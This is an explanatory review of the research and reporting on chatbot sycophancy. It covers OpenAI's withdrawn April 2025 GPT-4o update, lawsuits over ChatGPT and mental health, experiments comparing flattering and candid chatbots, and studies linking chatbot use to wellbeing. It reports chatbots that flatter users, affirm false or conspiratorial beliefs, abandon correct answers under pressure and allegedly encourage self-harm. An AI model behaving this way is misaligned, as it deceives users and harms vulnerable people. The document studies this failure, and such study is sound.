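OpenAI released the update to everyone between 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o now had a better personality. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

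Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, it began fully restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

The test users had liked HH, but the public reaction was hostile. One possible explanation is that people who complain loudly online are not a random sample, and the typical user may have gone on liking the update. OpenAI's explanation was that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that pleases someone in one reply may annoy them after a week. Either way, OpenAI learned of the problem because the flattery was blatant enough to mock, and milder flattery might not have drawn the same protest.

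That concern applies to GG, the version OpenAI released in late March and later went back to. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can account for little of this, and these cases cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. But some of these people used ChatGPT for many hours every day, and a measure of daily return would have counted them as successes.

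### New rules for releases

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, and to block releases on qualitative judgements even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, try some models with volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update. These changes address the failure well because they give testers' objections formal weight against favourable metrics.

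OpenAI's changes to the metrics were more modest. In its first account, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should make a single pleasant reply count for less, but satisfaction still measures what users think of the product. In an August 2025 statement about what it optimises ChatGPT for, the company promised better measures of "real-world usefulness over the long term". It also introduced reminders to take breaks and proposed a test its staff could apply, which was whether they would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

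The same statement still counted return visits as a sign of usefulness, although users had been more likely to return daily with HH. OpenAI adds that people whom ChatGPT truly helps will want to keep subscribing, but a person whose mistaken beliefs it has confirmed may want to as well.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to raise that metric. In August it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

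### Estimates of users in distress

The first columns of figures below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies those figures to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

| Sign found in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
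| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, because people in crisis also use chatbots, and some may get help from them.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such figures greatly. If 700 people in a million show real signs of psychosis, a detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. Most of the people it flags would therefore show no such signs.

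These figures are rough estimates, but they show why an ordinary A/B test could miss serious harm. A test on 10,000 users would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a bad update raised that number to ten, the test could not distinguish the increase from chance.

OpenAI therefore also tests models on difficult conversations chosen in advance, and it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard checks before release. An automated grader judged 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable on more than 1,000 conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the guides.

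Ratings by clinicians are a better check. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies about reliance from the new model than from GPT-4o, although pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the topics they rated. Unlike satisfaction ratings, these tests can show whether ChatGPT encouraged a lonely person to contact a friend, but they can't show whether the person did so or felt less lonely.

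### Advice from outside experts

In October 2025 OpenAI also appointed a council on wellbeing. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* describes eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI had said that the council would help it "define and measure well-being", work that the April release most obviously lacked. The council is advisory, and OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that the company remains responsible for its decisions.

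An early disagreement was over a planned mode that would let adults have erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the council unanimously opposed it at a briefing in January 2026. Members feared unhealthy emotional dependence and thought minors would get past the age checks. The council could record a warning, much as the tone team had done with HH, but could not stop a release.

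### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. Their reaction is evidence of what people can get from a warm and agreeable chatbot, and of how hard losing it can be. It isn't a defence of the April update, because these users missed GPT-4o as they had known it over many months.

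*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user said the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

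The protest lasted for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal substitute. A post could count under two headings. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, so they represent a committed minority.

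*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That fits many of the posts, but not all. People whose working methods depend on one model lose something when it disappears, as do people it helped through a bad evening. The benefit can be real even if they are attached to the model, since people are also attached to friends who are good for them.

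The posts can't show whether these users were better off with GPT-4o overall. Neither Lai nor Wu measured the users' mood, sleep or friendships before and after the change. OpenAI also removed the model from most users at once, which left no obvious comparison group like the one researchers had when they paid randomly chosen people to leave Facebook.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) noted that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered adjustable warmth and enthusiasm. Fortune (2026) estimated that this share could be about 100,000 people. A tiny share of users can therefore include many people who feel a real loss or come to harm.

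### Allegations in the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death suits. A complaint filed in March 2026 on behalf of a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman alleges that prolonged use of ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric problems and delusions, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

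On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company and Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Later that month, Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reported that New York's attorney general had demanded documents about how OpenAI keeps users engaged and about its model's tendency to flatter.

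On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises the filings, which allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

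OpenAI's admissions support only part of these accusations. The company has confirmed that it trained the model on users' ratings, that this probably increased sycophancy, and that it released the update despite its testers' doubts. According to the reporting on HH, users returning daily also counted in the model's favour. None of this establishes that OpenAI intended to make ChatGPT flatter people. A company that repeatedly selects whichever version brings users back can end up with a flattering chatbot without intending to, although a court may still find the company responsible.

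### The revised Model Spec

OpenAI has since added more about users' interests to its Model Spec. In October 2025 it stated explicitly that models should support people's real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganised the document around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the revised spec, models should serve what people value and treat people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it.

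The word "ordinarily" allows for cases in which a request is a poor guide to what someone values, such as when a person repeatedly asks to hear that a bad plan is brilliant. A thumbs-up from that person would be a poor guide for the same reason. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH, so how much the new wording protects users will depend on what OpenAI tests before each release.

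## User ratings of chatbots that flatter

The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update don't show whether the flattery made anyone worse off. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot or a more candid one, then compared their ratings with what they thought, felt or did afterwards. If people prefer answers that leave them worse off, their ratings won't show the harm.

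### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. Among replies that took a clear position, they calculated the share that explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

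The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model instructed to approve or disapprove. The approving model was realistic in that it took the user's side about as often as commercial chatbots do.

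The table gives the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
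| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattering replies were more certain they were right, less willing to make amends, and rated the replies more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Many described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest.

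Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released an earlier version of the paper in October, which covered two of these experiments and 1,604 people. In the experiment added later, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply lower and trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery changed their view of the dispute just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from the effect of flattery.

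Random assignment makes this strong evidence that flattery affects both ratings and intentions. However, the candid replies criticised the user and the experiments had no neutral group, so the results can't separate flattery making people more stubborn from criticism making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Participants also stated their intentions immediately after the chat, and may have behaved differently once they met the other person.

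In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed the lack of a neutral group by removing approving language from a model's replies in a second step. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the flattered group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral group. These results don't directly conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise. But they suggest that criticism in the candid replies may explain part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

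### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues' main evidence comes from five other studies with 3,075 participants. All five were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. They first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People valued emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from either.

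Flattering chatbots gave people the support they said they wanted from friends. Among 391 people who discussed a real problem, those with a flattering chatbot rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher than those with a neutral one, and its reassurance 0.73 higher. They did not find it significantly more informative. In a third study, with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would need slightly more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough.

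The longest study tested whether these reactions accumulate over time. It randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Users in the flattered group found their conversations more helpful than users in the neutral group did, felt better afterward, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This gap of 0.20 standard deviations would put a typical flattered user at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. A developer who compared ratings after each conversation would have chosen the flattering version and missed this difference.

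The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others, so the lower satisfaction did not come from seeing people less. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by its chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the flattered group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary relationships seem worse by comparison. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they did not separately manipulate how understood participants felt.

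These results are less worrying than the study's title suggests. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and flattery had no significant effect on three of the four main outcomes, including how well people felt others understood them. On the fourth, flattered users became nearly as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask people close to them. The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, so flattery would probably matter less in everyday use.

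In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a real benefit, and this may have been a sensible choice for one conversation. But three turns with each chatbot were too few for them to learn how it might affect their friendships.

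### How far ratings follow accuracy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users approve of a model that defends correct answers. They compared OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering.

All four versions answered 53% to 54% of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the strongly flattering version usually gave in, while the objective version usually did not.

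Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions: whether social media companies should moderate more content, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated the chatbot on a five-point scale. The last two columns give the difference from the objective version after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respectfulness | User satisfaction |
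|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version received the lowest ratings. Accuracy among the other three ranged from about 60% down to 9%, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Someone who compared only those three ratings could not have told that one version abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure.

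This doesn't mean that people preferred false answers, because the policy questions had no single correct answer and the accuracy test involved no human users. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its readiness to agree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or the way it disagreed. If the problem was its manner, a developer could perhaps make a chatbot that is both accurate and highly rated.

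People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the study's other tests. If the difference is real, it is hard to call it a harm, because someone who has just heard a good counterargument on a disputed question perhaps ought to be less confident. But losing confidence may feel unpleasant, and that would lower the chatbot's satisfaction score.

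Flattery did not detectably harm people's work in a practical task. Another 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, then revised them with feedback from one of the chatbot versions. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between chatbot versions. The task may have been too easy for bad feedback to matter.

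### Following advice without feeling better

A developer could also check whether people act on a chatbot's advice, which seems a better sign than ratings that the advice was useful. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested both whether people followed advice and whether they were better off. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies.

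Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, so the 75.6% partly reflects how readily people say yes to this question or take up small suggestions. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice.

Their wellbeing did not improve to match. Discussing a problem briefly lowered wellbeing, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to discuss than hobbies, but the two groups did not differ by the follow-up. Dangerous advice doesn't explain the lack of benefit, because an automated filter replaced potentially harmful replies, which made up only 0.09% of the total.

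This is good evidence against treating compliance as a measure of benefit, but it doesn't show that chatbots are useless for personal problems. The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so both groups could have gained equally. A single conversation is a weak treatment, and some career advice may take months to help.

One comparison within the trial supports using compliance as a measure of wellbeing. When Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot personal information about the user, 77.7% of users followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without that information, and users later reported higher wellbeing. These results do not prove that following the advice caused the improvement.

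In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effect of personal information over a longer period. They asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. People's ratings of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A company that sees users' opinions of its chatbot change over a week should therefore not assume that a new feature is responsible.

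Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This wariness gives some protection against obvious nonsense, but a flattering reply can give plausible reasons for what the user already wanted to do.

### Thumbs-up for distorted judgement

These experiments involved paid volunteers and conversations that researchers had arranged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do on their own, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The team included Anthropic staff and used an AI model to classify the conversations without showing researchers the private text.

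They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could leave someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

| Type | What creates the potential | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or encourages false beliefs | Claude agrees that the government is plotting against the user |
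| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life |

The definition uses the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a partner may get exactly the message they wanted, but they may also send something they would never have written themselves and later regret it.

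Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two types were rarer still at that level. Moderate or severe potential of some type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A flattering reply about a friend's motives is also harder to check than code that won't run.

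Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't simply that people who ask about relationships give higher ratings than people who ask about programming.

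The exception was conversations in which a user had visibly acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not their own. These received far fewer thumbs-up than average. For example, some users sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately. But the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. Many people who had regrets may never have returned to the conversation to mention them.

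Ratings stayed above average when users had visibly come to believe something false. Some had accepted conspiracy theories and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still believed them. These users had no reason to give a thumbs-down because, as far as they knew, Claude had helped them discover the truth. Deceived users may even be grateful, so ratings can miss harms that users don't recognise. Nozick's experience machine raises the same problem for any measure that relies on satisfaction.

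The data can't establish that distortion earns better ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. In an invented example, 70% of all rated conversations get a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of those with disempowerment potential. Given these same ratings, distortion raised approval if users in the second group would have given a candid reply a thumbs-up 60% of the time, but lowered it if they are generous raters who would have done so 90% of the time. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

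The experiments on flattery provide some of the missing comparison. Researchers randomly gave similar people different replies and found that people preferred the flattering ones. The experiments don't cover severe cases, such as users with delusions, because researchers could not ethically have a chatbot encourage them. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that users sometimes rate harmful replies highly, but not that they usually do.

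Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model gave such replies higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each. From larger and larger sets of these replies, they then selected the one scored highest by the reward model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Disempowering replies should have become more common among those selected as the sets grew if the model scored them above other replies, and rarer if it scored them below.

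Neither happened much. This is more reassuring than the raw thumbs data, and suggests that a reward model with broader aims does not simply copy users' approval. But it also means such training would do little to reduce the problem, at least on these deliberately difficult prompts.

### Users who notice flattery and dislike it

If most people recognised flattery and marked it down, their ratings would help developers remove it. Many users do recognise it, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026). The researchers collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. One user repeatedly proposed bad start-up ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it did not. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or noticed that it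 changed its position when they reworded a question. Some told it to be more critical.

Other users wanted the affirmation, and people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it entirely could hurt these people. The posts can't show whether the support helped in the long run. It's also unclear how common either reaction is, because the researchers searched for words related to flattery and so mostly found people with opinions about it.

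The experiments are better evidence that flattery has limited appeal. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study of choices, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot. Naveed and Fain's flattering versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users often. A company whose chatbot is already agreeable may therefore gain little approval by making it more so. Because making it less agreeable may lose approval, the company has a reason to leave the chatbot as it is.

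Asking for ratings after several weeks would solve much of the problem if flattery wears thin, as OpenAI suggested after the April rollback. It did not seem to in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, where the flattered group continued to find its conversations more helpful and its sense of being understood grew faster than the neutral group's. The crude praise that ChatGPT users mocked may become annoying sooner than agreement that feels like understanding.

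A trial in which people came to rate a flattering chatbot below a candid one would be strong evidence against the pattern, especially if they could see how its advice had turned out. It would also be strong evidence if the people who liked flattery most were doing better months later. No trial has found either so far, but the longest lasted only three weeks.

### Training against flattery

Developers can also train a chatbot on a standard other than the user's approval. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one attempt. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic focused on relationships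 because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations.

Users' own behaviour partly caused the sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people objected to its answer and 9% where they did not. People objected most often when discussing relationships. Someone who wants to hear that their partner is to blame can often get that answer by arguing or adding one-sided detail.

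Anthropic turned these patterns into artificial conversations for training. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded both against Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. A reply could therefore score well even if the user would have disliked it.

Unlike OpenAI in its April update, Anthropic used the thumbs buttons in this work to find test cases, because clicking one shares the conversation with the company. It selected shared conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and made the new models continue from partway through, as if they had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell on other topics.

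Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude models also did the grading in both training and measurement, so some of the gain may reflect what those models happen to detect. A person checked only a small subset of the classifications.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show how users acted on the guidance or whom they would have asked instead, and it proposes interviewing users afterwards.

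## Time spent with chatbots and companion apps

The longest of the flattery experiments lasted three weeks and compared ways of replying, not amounts of use. A company that runs a chatbot already logs how many minutes each person spends with it. If those minutes rose or fell with wellbeing, the company could use them to estimate how its users were doing.

### How much people use Claude, and how deliberately

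Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) tests this idea on Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use. It asked about life satisfaction, capability (confidence in their skills), self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*).

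Amount of use had almost no relationship with wellbeing, whether the researchers counted minutes, active days or conversations. Wellbeing was more closely linked to what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning how deliberately people used AI and how much they felt in control of it. People with higher intentionality scored higher on all four measures. The strongest correlation was 0.36, with self-knowledge, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the full report. Intentionality and self-knowledge therefore share about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared).

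Most people in the sample felt in control of their AI use. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports that 86% called it a deliberate choice and 69% said they could easily go a day without AI, although 38% sometimes turned to it out of habit.

The comparison between intentionality and minutes is somewhat biased in favour of intentionality. Intentionality and wellbeing were measured in the same questionnaire, so a person who tends to give favourable answers will score well on both. Minutes come from logs, which a person's mood on the day of the survey can't affect. Knowing why you use AI is also close in meaning to knowing yourself, which may be why that correlation was the strongest. And Claude's logs don't include any time users spent with ChatGPT. Still, a company would be most tempted to maximise the minutes in its own logs, and in this sample those minutes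 were a very poor guide to how users were doing.

Between March and September, average capability among the people who answered twice fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, while the other three measures barely changed. The drop is small, equivalent to nine in 100 people rating themselves one point lower. It was about three times as large among people aged 18 to 24, and 25% of them said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over.

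Heavier use doesn't seem to explain the decline. People whose use of Claude grew over the six months came to feel slightly more capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). That article concludes that AI is not to blame, which goes further than the data allow. Everyone in the study used Claude, so it can't show whether similar people without AI would have felt the same decline. AI could also have affected light and heavy users equally, in which case comparing them would not reveal the effect.

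### Who answers a survey, and who answers twice

Anthropic surveyed people who had chosen to use Claude, had kept using it and had agreed to answer questions. Someone who felt worse because of Claude and cancelled in February could not have appeared in the March survey. This self-selection can make a product look harmless because the people it suited least have already left.

About 72% of the first group then did not answer in September. The capability figures follow the same 624 people over time, so drop-out did not create the decline by changing the mix of people. But it could have hidden a larger decline, or an improvement, across the whole group. If capability had fallen by 0.3 points among the 1,568 people who didn't return, the average fall across everyone would be 0.24 points, not 0.09. If it had risen by 0.1 among them, the whole group would have improved by about 0.05 on average.

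### Three explanations for one correlation

According to Europa Press, Anthropic acknowledges that its study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. Any survey of use and wellbeing has this problem. For example, if a survey found that heavy chatbot users were lonelier than light users, that wouldn't show that chatbot use made them lonelier.

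| Explanation | Example | If heavy users cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Use makes people lonelier | Evenings with a chatbot replace evenings with friends | They become less lonely |
| Loneliness makes people use it more | Someone new to a city has nobody else to talk to | They stay as lonely, or become lonelier |
| Something else causes both | Losing a job means more free time and fewer colleagues | Their loneliness doesn't change |

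The second explanation, that loneliness leads people to use chatbots more, is called reverse causation. If a company wrongly concluded that heavy use causes loneliness, it might limit use and take away some people's only comfort. If it wrongly concluded that loneliness causes heavy use, it would believe it was helping its loneliest users while its product made them lonelier.

A correlation near zero is just as hard to interpret, because

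difference between heavy and light users = effect of use + difference that existed anyway

Heavy users might have more absorbing jobs and, without chatbots, score five points higher on wellbeing than light users. If heavy use lowered their wellbeing by five points, a survey would find no difference between the groups. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with harm, benefit or no effect. It is evidence against inferring wellbeing from minutes of use, but it doesn't show that heavy use is harmless.

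Surveying the same people twice helps with reverse causation, because researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start. But losing a job between the two surveys could make someone both use a chatbot more and feel worse. Only random assignment deals with both problems. If researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot more or less, the two groups should on average be equally lonely and equally likely to lose their jobs, apart from any effect of the chatbot.

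### Companionship on Character.AI

Total minutes also combine very different kinds of use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters such as friends, romantic partners and therapists. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. The researchers measured wellbeing by averaging six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Of the participants, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages.

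11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing (a regression estimate of +0.27). At the same intensity, people who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than everyone else (−0.48). A company that looked only at total use would have seen its link to higher wellbeing but missed the lower wellbeing among people who mainly wanted companionship.

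The favourable pattern is the less reliable of the two. Five of the seven questions measuring intensity asked about emotional connection and how far chatbots had become part of daily life, so intensity here isn't a count of minutes, and people who enjoy the app will score higher on those questions. Among the participants who shared their histories, intensity had no clear relationship with wellbeing, while companionship was still associated with lower wellbeing.

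Zhang and colleagues also asked how willing people were to tell chatbots about personal matters. Among people who used the app mainly for other reasons, more self-disclosure went with slightly higher wellbeing (+0.08). Among those who used it mainly for companionship, it went with lower wellbeing (−0.30), a difference of −0.38. This is surprising because confiding in other people usually goes with better wellbeing. However, the difference was not significant when the team identified companionship users from their descriptions of their chatbots instead of their stated main reason.

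Zhang and colleagues accept that reverse causation could explain their results. In the chat histories, emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the conversations with high self-disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18%. People who tell a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide were probably unhappy before they opened the app.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot. Chatbot companionship looked neither better nor worse for these people than for others, so the study doesn't support the claim that chatbots make up for missing friends, or the claim that companion apps do the most damage to people with nobody else.

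### A year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. The first survey had 1,182 respondents and the second had 439. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing, after adjusting for initial wellbeing and later use. People who used chatbots intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing.

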